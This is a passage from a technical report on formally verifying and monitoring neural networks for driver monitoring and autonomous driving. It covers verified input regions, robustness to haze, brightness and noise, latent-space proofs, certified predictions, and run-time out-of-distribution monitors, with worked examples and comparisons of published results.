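The engineer then needs to know the right class for the counterexample. With MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues could see that the image still showed a 1, but nobody can tell from 21 numbers about a driver's eyes, heart and pedals how long a takeover would have taken. If the cluster's label is right, the network has misclassified the counterexample and retraining may correct it. If the true class changes inside the cluster, the network may be right and the region is too large. Retraining with the cluster's label would then introduce an error, so the engineer should shrink or split the region instead.

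Grese and Pasareanu suggest "amplifying" counterexamples before retraining, presumably by generating variations of each one, because a handful of new examples would have little effect among 2 million observations. In Safe-SCAD, with five minutes of verification per region, the number of regions with a proved radius of zero fell from 464 to 116 after retraining. The largest proved radius barely increased, so retraining seems to have helped mostly where the network had been inconsistent right next to a cluster's centre. Even a region with a nonzero radius may be too small to contain another driver's readings.

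Retraining changes the network's weights, so every earlier proof no longer applies. The engineer has to verify all the regions again, including those that had no problems, and test whether accuracy has dropped elsewhere. The clusters can stay as they are because they depend only on the data.

When a verifier times out, the engineer needs more computing rather than more training. The engineer can allow more time, try a different verifier, or split the region into smaller pieces, which are easier to verify individually. Running a verifier for an hour on each of Safe-SCAD's 116 remaining zero-radius regions would take one machine less than five days, and verifiers have become much faster since the project ended. If the full proof still fails, the engineer can at least try to prove targeted robustness against the most dangerous error.

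Where there are no training data, the remedy is to record more drivers. A better verifier may well prove that the network predicts "fast" throughout an empty part of the input space, but nobody knows whether drivers with such readings are fast. Gopinath and colleagues suggest using small clusters as a guide. If these are sparse, the region probably lacks data. Dense ones are more likely caused by noise or redundant features, and more data of the same kind would only produce more small clusters, so they recommend clustering on fewer, more relevant features in that case. Safe-SCAD's thousands of single points could have either cause, or both.

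### Measuring coverage

The number of regions says little about their usefulness, since 10,000 tiny regions may miss almost every new driver. A better measure is the share of new inputs that fall inside a region. For N held-out inputs, meaning inputs that played no part in training or clustering,

coverage = (number of held-out inputs with ‖x − c_j‖ ≤ r_j for at least one region j) / N,

where c_j and r_j are the centre and proved radius of region j. If 620 of 1,000 held-out inputs lie inside regions, coverage is 62%.

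The published version of DeepSafe clusters all the labelled data, including the test set. This is reasonable for finding counterexamples, but it leaves no data for measuring coverage, so the engineer has to set some aside before clustering.

For DeepTake, the choice of held-out data also matters. A random split of the observations would put nearly identical readings from one takeover event into both parts and make coverage look far too high. It is better to build the regions from 16 drivers, measure coverage on the seventeenth, and repeat this for every driver. Coverage measured this way could be low because some of DeepTake's inputs, such as gender and the questionnaire answers, hardly change from moment to moment and tie each region to the people who supplied the data.

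Volume is an almost useless measure when there are many features, although it may seem more objective because it doesn't depend on a sample of drivers. In two dimensions, a circle that touches all four sides of a square fills 79% of it. In 21 dimensions, a ball that touches every side of a box fills about seven billionths of it. Reducing the ball's radius by 10% removes 89% of its volume, and halving the radius leaves less than a two-millionth, but either change may affect many drivers or none.

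Most of the box is also irrelevant, because no driver would produce those combinations of readings. A set of regions could therefore fill half the box without containing any real drivers, and a negligible share of the volume could be enough to contain most of them.

### Searching the whole input space

DeepSafe checks only regions that contain data. Other methods start with a box of possible inputs and try to find every part of it where a property holds. This is harder than ordinary verification, which can stop at the first counterexample. An exact method runs a verifier on the box, cuts the box in half if some inputs satisfy the property and others violate it, and repeats the process on each half. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took almost four hours on a network with only two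 inputs.

Their own method, ε-ProVe, replaces the verifier with random sampling. The algorithm draws n random inputs from a box and calculates the network's margin for each. It lists the box as safe if all the margins satisfy the property and treats it as unsafe if all violate it. If the results are mixed, it halves the box and repeats the test on both halves, until the pieces reach a minimum width w (the ε in the method's name, which is not a perturbation radius).

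The guarantee is statistical. Suppose that more than a fraction 1 − R of a box violates the property. The probability that n random inputs all miss the violations is then below Rⁿ, so the confidence in a clean result is

1 − Rⁿ.

For R = 0.995 and a single box, 1,379 samples give 99.9% confidence. A long list of boxes needs more samples per box, because each box is another chance to be wrong. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500 samples per box, which is enough for 99.9% confidence in a list of 10,000 boxes.

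| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share listed as safe | Reference value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network 1 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s |
| Small test network 2 | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% (exact) | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (sampling) | 60.6 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (sampling) | 26.9 s |

The robot network, with 22 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, is the closest to DeepTake, and ε-ProVe took only a minute on it. However, the 64.72% applies only to one chosen situation, such as an obstacle in front of the robot, not to everything its sensors could register.

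Up to 0.5% of each "safe" box may still consist of violations, and inputs from real drivers could fall there. A box therefore counts as a verified region only after a verifier has confirmed it. In two further tests, ε-ProVe listed the entire box as safe, and Marzari and colleagues confirmed the result with a conventional verifier.

They also prove a guarantee on how much of the safe space the method finds. If the safe space consists of boxes at least k times as wide as w, the method finds at least a fraction

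((k − 2) / k)ᵈ

of it, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10 and two inputs, this is 64%. For 21 inputs, it is 0.9%. The theorem also requires 1 − R to be smaller than wᵈ. With 21 inputs and R = 0.995, w would have to be at least 78% of each feature's full range, which is too coarse for the theorem to guarantee anything. The method may still find most of the safe space in practice, as it did for the robot, but for a network like DeepTake there is no useful guarantee that it will.

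*Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (Marzari, 2026) presents two later methods that build on the same idea, alongside ε-ProVe. RF-ProVe looks for a compact description of all the inputs that lead to a given output. This could be useful in a car, because a list of thousands of boxes takes time to search. PT-LiRPA uses random samples to tighten the linear bounds that ordinary verifiers calculate. The tighter bounds hold with a stated probability, not with certainty, so an engineer has to keep PT-LiRPA's results separate from proofs. Marzari also uses a list of safe and unsafe regions to design a safeguard for a navigating robot, which is similar to the use Grese and Pasareanu propose for driver monitoring.

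For a takeover predictor, DeepSafe is the better starting point. ε-ProVe could list every part of the input space where DeepTake predicts "fast", but it uses no labels, so the list would include regions where no driver has ever been observed. ε-ProVe would be more useful for searching around a DeepSafe cluster, where it could quickly suggest larger regions for a verifier to confirm.

### Constant but wrong

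A verified region can have the wrong label even if the clustering and the verifier both work perfectly. Gopinath and colleagues call this an invalid safety region and attribute it to training data that are not representative enough. Suppose a cluster contains 50 readings from drivers in their twenties, all of whom took over within 2.6 seconds. The network has learned to predict "fast" there, and the verifier proves that it does so throughout the region. A 70-year-old with the same readings might need seven seconds. The search for counterexamples can't reveal the error, because it looks for inputs where the network disagrees with the cluster's label, and here the network and the label agree.

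More representative data would not always solve the problem. DeepTake has no input for the driver's age or the type of hazard, so two takeovers can have the same 21 readings and different outcomes. In a region where this happens, no single label is right for every takeover, and the best a network can do is predict the most common outcome.

The only way to find these errors is to compare the region's class with what new drivers do, which takes a lot of data. By the formula behind ε-ProVe, if 20 independent takeovers in a region all match its class, the engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate there is below about 14%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 takeovers with no errors. DeepTake's entire dataset has 765 takeovers, spread over thousands of regions.

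## Verifying networks that read camera images

A camera-based monitoring network receives a face or eye image instead of DeepTake's 21 measurements. A greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels gives it 50,176 inputs, each a brightness value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). DeepSafe already did badly on images of handwritten digits, which have only 784 pixels.

### Pixel distance and likeness

The Euclidean distance between two images is a poor measure of whether they show the same thing. Suppose the light in the cabin changes and every pixel of a 224 × 224 face image becomes brighter by 0.1. The distance from the original is 0.1 × √50,176 = 22.4. If the driver's eyes close instead, changing 400 pixels by 0.5 each, the distance is only 0.5 × √400 = 10. Any ball around the original that includes the brighter image therefore also includes the image with closed eyes.

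Measuring only the largest change in any pixel reverses the order in this example, with values of 0.1 and 0.5. But a shadow across the face can also change pixels by 0.5, so a box wide enough to include the shadow again includes the closed eyes.

In practice, the provable boxes are far too small for either. In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured how far the pixels of traffic-sign images could change before a small network misclassified them. For the six images they list, the limit was between 0.002 and 0.010, or roughly 0.5 to 2.5 grey levels on the usual 0–255 scale. The network could still classify the same images correctly through a great deal of simulated haze, and which of two networks was more robust sometimes depended on whether the test used pixel changes or haze.

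Removing the distance limit and searching all possible images does not help either. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that this always produces counterexamples unlike anything a camera would record, such as images without texture. Image networks such as Driver-Net are also much larger than DeepTake. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller sets of realistic inputs.

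### Brightness, haze and blur as parameters

DeepCert changes the whole image according to one physical parameter. For uniform haze of colour C, each pixel x becomes

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where ε runs from 0 (no haze) to 1 (nothing visible but haze). If C is black, the formula reduces to x′ = (1 − ε)x, which darkens the image. The original pixels are known constants, so ε is the only unknown, however many pixels there are.

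Two pixels are enough to show the difference. Let the white of an eye have brightness x₁ = 0.8 and the skin beside it x₂ = 0.4, and let a network's margin for "open" over "closed" be

m = x₁ − x₂ − 0.2.

To cover darkening of up to 30%, the verifier must check every ε in the interval [0, 0.3]. The margin on that interval is

m = 0.8(1 − ε) − 0.4(1 − ε) − 0.2 = 0.2 − 0.4ε,

which never falls below 0.08, so the prediction stays "open". An ordinary pixel box would let x₁ vary between 0.56 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.28 and 0.4 independently. It includes the point (0.56, 0.4), where m = −0.04. That counterexample darkens the eye but not the skin next to it, which a uniform change in lighting cannot do.

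Brightening needs one more step because a pixel cannot exceed 1. For changes of up to 20% in either direction, the engineer can write

x′ = min(1, (1 + b)x), with b in [−0.2, 0.2].

Since min(1, t) = 1 − ReLU(1 − t), this formula can serve as an extra layer in front of the network, and a standard verifier can handle the combined network. DeepCert instead adds the haze formula to Marabou's constraints.

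Contrast and blur are harder. DeepCert's contrast formula, before it cuts values off at 0 and 1, is

x′ = (x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε).

The division makes the contrast formula nonlinear in ε. However, the formula equals 0.5 + a(x − 0.5) with a = 1/(1 − ε), which is linear in a, so an engineer could verify an interval of a instead. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights depend on ε through a bell curve, which has no such simple substitute. Paterson and colleagues formally verified only haze and tested contrast and blur.

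Testing can miss errors because a network may fail at a low level of haze and recover at a higher one. Paterson and colleagues tested by repeated halving, which assumes that this does not happen. For 30 traffic-sign images, testing and proof gave the same limits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, testing put the limit for one image at ε = 0.365, but Marabou found an error at 0.0723. The network was also wrong at 0.15, right at 0.18 and 0.2, and wrong again at 0.365. Testing at a few fixed levels can also miss errors. *Gaze4HRI* (2026), a benchmark of gaze estimation for robots, uses four lamp settings, so its tests would miss an error that occurs only between two of them.

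A completed proof shows that the network assigns one image its correct class at every haze level up to the limit. The proof assumes that the formula describes real haze and that the haze does not change the correct class. The first assumption is questionable for driver monitoring, because low sun may light half a face while the camera adjusts its exposure. Engineers can add parameters for such effects, but each added parameter enlarges the set that the verifier has to cover. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with a different change, the distortion of a flat scene when the camera's viewpoint shifts.

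A high limit can also be misleading. Two of the traffic-sign networks assigned a completely hazed image to the 50 km/h class, which made that class look almost immune to haze. If a driver-monitoring network classified a black image as "attentive", its "attentive" predictions would look robust to darkness for the same reason. Engineers should therefore check which class the network assigns to completely hazed or black images.

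### Verifying only the later layers

Cheng and colleagues avoid pixels altogether. The early layers of an image network reduce the picture to a much shorter list of numbers, and the later layers calculate the output from that list. The verifier analyses only the later layers:

1. The engineer runs the training images through the network and records the numbers at a chosen layer.
2. The engineer encloses them in a region S. If one neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, its interval is [−0.1, 0.6].
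3. The verifier tries to prove that no list n in S leads to a forbidden output.
4. During driving, a monitor checks that the current numbers lie in S and raises a warning if they do not.

The engineer must also say when an output is forbidden. "Attentive" is wrong for a driver whose eyes are closed, but nobody can write "eyes closed" as a formula over pixels. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a second, small network h to recognise the situation from the same numbers n. In a driver-monitoring version, with g standing for the later layers, the verifier would have to prove

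g(n) ≠ "attentive" for every n in S with h(n) = "eyes closed".

Setting a separate interval for each neuron often makes S too large. Suppose two neurons, n₁ and n₂, each range from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.5 + n₁ − n₂. The margin can then be as low as −0.5. If n₂ never exceeds n₁ by more than 0.3 in the training data, adding that limit to S raises the minimum to 0.2. Cheng and colleagues record such differences between neighbouring neurons, and the monitor has to check these differences as well as the intervals.

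They applied the method to an Audi network that suggests where a car should drive next, using images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. They proved that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but could not prove that it never suggests going straight there. For some situations, such as traffic in the neighbouring lane, h performed little better than chance. They suspect the network discards details it does not need to produce its output. A network trained only to detect closed eyes might likewise discard information about whether the driver is holding a phone.

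The monitor can check that the numbers lie in S, but nothing checks during driving that h recognises the situation correctly. Cheng and colleagues account for h's errors with γ, the probability that the situation is present and h misses it, which leaves a guarantee of 1 − γ. This guarantee can be misleading when the situation is rare. If 2% of images show closed eyes and h misses one in 20 of them, γ is 0.1% and the guarantee is 99.9%, yet the proof does not cover 5% of the images with closed eyes. Drivers with sunglasses might account for many of the misses, since the early layers could produce ordinary numbers for dark lenses.

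### Verifying in the latent space of a generative model

A generative model can supply realistic images for the verifier to search. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z and a decoder network D generates an image from z. The latent space is the set of all possible lists z. Their method, SEVIN, compresses road images of 80 × 64 pixels from 5,120 numbers to eight.

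Parameshwaran and Wang group the compressed images by steering action and enclose each group in a convex polytope C, a many-sided shape with flat faces and no dents. They then connect the decoder to the steering network F, which gives a combined network

H(z) = F(D(z)),

and use α,β-CROWN to check that H(z) stays within the permitted steering range A for every z in C. For changes in brightness or motion blur, they add altered images to the data, train a new autoencoder and build new polytopes.

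Two steering networks were tested on a simulated track against five requirements, such as never steering right in a left-hand bend. On unaltered images, both networks met all five, and each proof took less than a second. The larger network, ResNet18, still met all five with brightness between 60% and 140% of the original, but failed two when the range grew to 50–150%. The smaller network, NvidiaNet, already failed one requirement at 80–120%. Verifying two of the brightness requirements directly on pixels took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds per query, roughly seven to eleven times as long.

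The proof covers every image that the decoder draws from C. To apply it to a real image, engineers have to assume that redrawing the image barely changes the network's output. Parameshwaran and Wang aim for a difference of about 1%, which engineers can measure on recorded images but not guarantee for new ones. Redrawing may distort the eyes most. Training penalises the average squared error over all pixels, and the eyelids in the earlier example cover less than 1% of the image, so a decoder can draw them badly and still have a low average error. Engineers also cannot rely on the decoder to draw sunglasses if nobody in its training data wore any.

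The labeling also assumes that every point in C belongs to the same steering group. This may be false for points between the examples, just as a DeepSafe cluster can extend across a true class boundary. For example, a polytope around images of open-eyed drivers with different head positions could include an image of a closed-eyed driver. The paper describes the labels as recorded steering actions, but its formula sorts images by the network's own output. A proof using the formula's labels would show that the network is consistent, but not that it steers correctly.

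### Robustness tests on eyes and faces

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have formally verified a network for gaze, drowsiness or distraction, so the available evidence comes from tests. The most thorough are in *Beyond aggregate scores* (Florez-Zela, 2026), a single-author preprint that compares six compact networks for telling open eyes from closed ones. Florez-Zela trained the networks on near-infrared images of 26 people and tested them on five others, then added noise, blur and brightness changes. The preprint also tests the networks on a second dataset of colour images of 14 people in everyday settings.

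The table gives results for three of the networks. The first three columns of numbers are Macro-F1, the average of the F1-scores for the two classes. The last column gives the lowest share of either class that a network retrained on the second dataset recognised under any of 21 alterations.

| Network | New people, clean images | New people, mild noise | Second dataset | Lowest share recognised |
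|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.979 | 0.461 | 0.603 | 18% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.957 | 0.461 | 0.207 | 0% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.975 | 0.969 | 0.777 | 31% |

Mild noise made MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2 classify every open eye as closed. Their accuracy would still have been 86%, because 86% of the test images show closed eyes. Under moderate noise, EfficientFormer-L1 classified almost every eye as open, which is the more dangerous mistake. None of the six networks passed Florez-Zela's safety screen, which required them to recognise at least half of the images in each class under each of the 21 alterations.

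All six were much more robust to changes in brightness. Macro-F1 stayed above 0.92 even in the condition labelled severe, so a network could be proven robust to brightness changes and still fail on a noisy image. Pixel boxes can cover noise, but they would have to be large. The mild noise had a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, so in an image of 50,176 pixels, about three would change by more than 40 levels, or 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limits that Paterson and colleagues found for traffic signs were at most 0.010.

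The drop on the second dataset is harder to interpret because the people, cameras, lighting and head positions all changed at once, and the labels marked blinks instead of closed eyes. Retraining on that dataset raised ShuffleNetV2's Macro-F1 by 0.48 on the people available for comparison, but also made it miss more blinks. The good results on clean infrared images of new people come from only five individuals.

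Florez-Zela did not test covered eyes. The best figures for sunglasses come from *Spatiotemporal Facial Action Unit Detection using Twin Cycle Autoencoders for Driver Monitoring* by Sai Sidharth D (2026). It is another single-author preprint, gives no affiliation, and deserves some caution. The network detects small facial movements in near-infrared video of 45 people in a driving simulator. Sunglasses lowered the F1-scores for three movements around the eyes and brows by 25 to 28 points, for example from 66.9 to 39.2 for tightened eyelids, but lowered the score for a movement at the corner of the mouth by less than three. The average F1-score across all nine movements was 65.9 by day and 59.4 in simulated night.

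Real driving is probably harder. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) notes that simulated data usually contain too few examples of glare, poor light and reflections from sunglasses, or none at all. The dataset in *What Do You See in Vehicle?* (2024) has 44,705 images of 125 people in real cars, but it covers only the hours between 9 am and 7 pm and includes only a few people wearing sunglasses. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) says that the reliability of gaze estimators in real driving has not been explored enough.

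### Counterexamples whose true label has changed

People who look at a counterexample image will sometimes agree with the network's classification. If a verifier alters a photograph until an open eye looks closed, "closed" is the correct classification, even though the change in output violates local robustness.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They let an expert assign an image x′ a set of acceptable labels, O(x′), because some images resemble more than one class. A counterexample is false if

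f(x′) ∈ O(x′),

meaning that the network's answer is acceptable for the altered image.

They ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 handwritten digits and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.03. It found 695 counterexamples for one network. Nine other networks replaced the expert, and a label counted as acceptable if at least three of them predicted it. By this test, 6.9% of the counterexamples were false. When the researchers looked at the images, they judged 79 false, or 11.4% (the paper gives 12.9%, which does not match its counts). On CIFAR-10, they checked one network's counterexamples by hand and found that 5.7% were false. Most counterexamples were therefore real errors, at least for changes this small.

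Afzal and colleagues also changed the property so that the network may give any label that is acceptable for the original image according to the nine networks. This cut the share of false counterexamples for the digit network to 3.2%. The same change would be risky for an eye-state network with two classes. If both "open" and "closed" are acceptable for a half-closed eye, every prediction satisfies the property, so proving it is useless. A third class for half-closed eyes would help, because the engineer could then accept "open" or "half-closed" and still forbid "closed".

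A large movement through SEVIN's latent space could close a driver's eyes, so a counterexample there may only show that the polytope is too big. Darkening an image never closes the eyes, but at some point nobody can tell whether they are open. An engineer could find that point by showing people images at different darkness levels, without the originals, and end the verified interval where their answers stop matching the known labels. Beyond it, neither "open" nor "closed" is justified, but a network with only those two classes will still output one.

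## Flagging inputs outside the verified regions while driving

Engineers finish these proofs before the car goes on sale. On the road, the network receives readings that nobody has analysed, and the software has to check quickly whether a proof covers them. Grese and Pasareanu suggest using verified regions as run-time "guards" or giving them to a safety controller in a searchable form. Engineers can also certify the current input directly, compare the network's internal values with those from training, or use statistics to detect unusual inputs. Only the region lookup and direct certification prove anything about the prediction.

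### Looking up a stored region

The car stores the centre, proved radius r and class of every region. An input passes the check if it lies within the proved radius of at least one centre.

The two-feature network from the earlier hand calculation predicts "attentive" when its margin

m = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

is positive. Case splitting proved that prediction for every input within 0.25 of (0.3, 0.6), measured by the largest single difference. The point (0.5, 0.7) differs from the centre by 0.2 and 0.1, so its distance is 0.2 and it passes. The point (0.6, 0.7) differs by 0.3 and 0.1, so the software flags it. The network still classifies it as "attentive", with a margin of 0.2, but the car has no stored proof for it.

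The car can find the current input's class by running the network, without a proof. The lookup adds a guarantee about similar readings, which matters because sensors are never exact. If an input is at distance d from the centre, everything within r − d of that input also lies inside the region. For (0.5, 0.7), the guarantee covers sensor errors of up to 0.05. If the errors could reach 0.1, the engineer should accept only inputs within 0.15 of the centre, which would exclude (0.5, 0.7).

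The software must rescale each reading with the averages and standard deviations from training, because the regions are defined on that scale. It should also compare the region's stored class with the network's current output. A mismatch should be impossible, so it would indicate a fault, such as a list of regions left over from an older version of the network.

For DeepTake, a region consists of 21 coordinates, a radius and a class. At four bytes per number, each region takes 92 bytes, so 10,000 regions fit into less than a megabyte. Storing a small region around each of the 2 million observations would take about 184 megabytes. The simplest search compares the input with every region in turn. For 10,000 regions, this takes at most 210,000 feature comparisons, or about 0.2 milliseconds at a billion comparisons per second. Searching 2 million regions would take about 42 milliseconds. These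 are rough estimates, and the search can usually rule out a region after comparing the first few features.

Checking only the region with the nearest centre is faster than checking every region, but it can give the wrong answer because the regions have different radii. An input might be 0.1 from the centre of a region with radius 0.05, and 0.3 from the centre of another with radius 0.4. It lies outside the first region but inside the second. A safer method is to group neighbouring regions, store a box around each group, and skip every group whose box does not contain the input. With 10,000 regions in 100 equal groups, an input inside five of the boxes needs 100 box tests and 500 region tests. In 21 dimensions the boxes may overlap a lot, so the reduction in tests could be much smaller.

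### Certifying the current input directly

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, developed a method that needs no stored regions. Their GloRo networks test each new input by comparing the lead of the winning class with the most that this lead could shrink nearby. The limit on shrinkage comes from a Lipschitz bound, a number K_i that caps how fast the raw score z_i can change:

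|z_i(x′) − z_i(x)| ≤ K_i ‖x′ − x‖.

Suppose the network assigns x to class c. Within a distance ε of x, the score of c can fall by at most K_c ε, and the score of another class j can rise by at most K_j ε. Therefore

z_c(x′) − z_j(x′) ≥ z_c(x) − z_j(x) − (K_c + K_j)ε.

If the right-hand side is positive for every j, no input within ε gets a different class. GloRo networks carry out this test through an additional output,

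z_⊥ = the largest value of z_j(x) + (K_c + K_j)ε over all j ≠ c.

If z_⊥ is the highest score, the network outputs "not certified" instead of a class. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version, which bounds the margin itself with a single constant K and certifies the input if the margin exceeds Kε.

K is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch the Euclidean distance between two inputs. In the two-feature network, this factor is √2 for the first layer, 1 for the ReLUs and √2 for the last layer, so K = 2. With ε = 0.05, Kε is 0.1, which is less than the margin of 0.2 at (0.6, 0.7), so GloRo certifies the input that failed the lookup.

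The largest radius that GloRo can certify there is 0.2/2 = 0.1, although the nearest change of class is about 0.141 away, at (0.7, 0.8). The test is cautious because it assumes the steepest slope everywhere, while this network is that steep only where both units are on. At (0.65, 0.77), the margin is 0.08 and the nearest change of class is about 0.057 away, so the prediction is robust at ε = 0.05. GloRo still flags it because the margin is less than 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) acknowledges that a loose bound can make a GloRo network reject more inputs than necessary.

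In a deep network with ordinary training, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. For one image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the bound was on the order of ten million, so even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only about a millionth. Leino and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep the bound small, which reduced it to 15.8. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.0%, but the share of test images classified correctly and with a certificate rose from zero to 58.4%.

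Calinescu and colleagues added a GloRo check with a Euclidean radius of 0.05 to their driver-monitoring network. Slightly under half of the test inputs passed. The guarantee is also fairly weak. If all 21 features change by the same amount, it covers changes of only about 0.011 in each, roughly a hundredth of a standard deviation on DeepTake's scale.

### Comparing neuron activations with training

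An activation monitor records the values that some of the network's neurons take during training and warns if the current values look different. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes two common versions. A min-max monitor stores each neuron's lowest and highest values, like the interval monitor for camera networks. An on-off monitor records which neurons exceed a threshold and warns if the current pattern never occurred in training. DeepTake's last hidden layer has eight neurons, which allow at most 256 patterns. Storing one bit per pattern to mark whether it occurred in training would take 32 bytes.

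A warning proves that no training input produced the same internal values, but an unusual input may not trigger one. In the two-feature network, (0.5, 0.7) and the absurd reading (0.5, 30) both turn the first unit off and the second on, because an on-off pattern ignores how large the values are. A min-max monitor would flag the absurd reading, but it could miss an unusual combination of individually normal values.

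Activation monitors also raise false alarms, because training data never include every harmless variation in lighting or sensor noise. Cheng reduces them by using the bounds from formal verification to build the monitor:

1. For each training input, calculate the range of every monitored neuron when the input, or the output of an earlier layer, changes by up to Δ.
2. In a min-max monitor, widen the stored limits to include these ranges.
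3. In an on-off monitor, accept both "on" and "off" for a neuron whose range crosses the threshold.

If a training input is (0.3, 0.6) and Δ = 0.1 for each feature, the first unit receives between −0.5 and −0.1 and stays off. The second receives between −0.3 and 0.1 and could be off or on, so the monitor accepts both "off, off" and "off, on". An ordinary monitor built from this one input would accept only "off, off" and raise a false alarm at (0.4, 0.65).

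Cheng proves that the resulting monitor never warns about an input within Δ of a training input. This guarantee rules out certain false alarms but not missed errors, since even a monitor that never warned would satisfy it. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised a warning.

In a preliminary test on an indoor race track, the new method reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor detected unfamiliar conditions, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, about as often as before. At 30 images per second, it would still raise a false alarm about every 27 seconds.

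### Statistical detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A simple statistical detector checks whether the input's properties lie within their usual ranges. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a network that locates runways in images from landing aircraft. The researchers calculate each training image's brightness, saturation, amount of edge detail and entropy (a measure of how varied the image is). They fit a statistical distribution to each property and flag any new image with an extreme value.

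For a network with 21 measured features, an engineer could check each feature in the same way. If each check excluded the most extreme 1% of normal values and the features varied independently, the checks together would flag 19% of normal inputs. Wider limits would reduce the false alarms but catch fewer unusual readings. Separate limits also miss strange combinations, such as a high speed with a fully pressed brake pedal. A detector can catch some of these combinations by measuring an input's distance to the nearest training inputs instead, but this search takes longer.

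Some departures from normal conditions can be detected without statistics. Dario and colleagues also check directly whether the aircraft is within its operational design domain, for example whether its roll angle is at most 10 degrees. A car could check its speed and road type in the same way. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that their driver-monitoring design is limited by having no run-time check for leaving the design domain, and give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in snow. A follow-up on mobile robots, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), designs a new controller after the network is updated.

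### Stable, correct, familiar, or a broken sensor

The checks measure different things, and a good result on one can hide a bad result on another. Suppose all training inputs for the two-feature network had values between 0 and 1. The network predicts "attentive" in every row below.

| Reading and driver | Stable within 0.05? | Correct? | Familiar? | Sensors working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.7), attentive driver | yes | yes | yes | yes |
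| (0.5, 0.7), daydreaming driver | yes | no | yes | yes |
| (0.7, 0.75), attentive driver | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (−4, 0), sleeping driver | yes | no | no | yes |
| (0.3, 0.6), frozen sensors, sleeping driver | yes | no | yes | no |

The network misclassifies the sleeping driver at (−4, 0), but GloRo still certifies the prediction. Both units are off, so the margin is 0.5, which is far above 0.1. The proof is valid because all similar readings would get the same wrong class. An activation monitor that records values after the ReLUs would also miss this reading, because both units output zero, as they do for the familiar input (0.3, 0.6). The region lookup flags the reading because it is 4.3 away from the centre, and a simple range check on the inputs flags it too.

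The input from the frozen sensors passes all of the checks because it is ordinary, though out of date. To detect the freeze, the software has to check the sensors themselves, for example by comparing timestamps or testing whether pupil size has stayed exactly the same for several seconds.

No run-time check can establish that a prediction is correct, because the driver's true state is unknown at that moment. Even perfect answers to the other questions would not reveal the mistake about the daydreaming driver.

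### How many errors the monitors catch

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on 2,212 synthetic runway images, of which the network got 20.2% wrong. Besides the design-domain rules and image statistics, they tested an activation monitor that draws boxes around the last-layer values of correct detections. They report results as shares of all images, which the table converts to the share of wrong predictions each monitor missed and the share of correct predictions it rejected.

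In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) studied a detector that finds road users in lidar scans (distance measurements made with lasers). Their monitor summarises the detector's activations and predicts whether the detector has missed an object. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes FAME, a monitor for failures that a perception system does not report.

| Monitor | Missed errors | False alarms |
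|---|---|---|
| Runways: design-domain rules | 77% | 20% |
| Runways: image statistics | 80% | 19% |
| Runways: activation boxes | 80% | 8% |
| Runways: all three | 52% | 39% |
| Lidar: TRIM, one frame | 5% | 82% |
| Lidar: TRIM, four frames | 5% | 76% |
| Lidar: TRIM, four frames, higher threshold | 20% | 50% |
| FAME | 2 of 31 | 0 of 100 |

The image statistics flagged 20% of the wrong predictions and 19% of the correct ones, so on these images, unfamiliar appearance was almost unrelated to whether the network was right. The activation boxes flagged about as many wrong predictions but less than half as many correct ones.

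The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues altered the images. With mild noise, the image statistics caught every error but also rejected 99.7% of the correct predictions. With severe noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the activation boxes missed 94% of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many correct predictions for use in safety-critical systems.

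Yatbaz and colleagues achieved TRIM's low miss rate by setting its threshold to catch 95% of errors. At that threshold, fewer than one in five warnings would be genuine, because only 15% of the frames contained a miss. A simpler detector, which measured the distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames, did worse, with 87% false alarms.

FAME has by far the best figures, but they come from small samples. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, according to the paper, and with only 31 failures the true miss rate could plausibly be around 20%. FAME's developers also tune its thresholds on both normal and difficult cases, so it may do less well in conditions they did not anticipate. None of these experiments involved drivers, and the large differences between tasks make it risky to assume any of the rates would apply in a car.

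### Run-time cost

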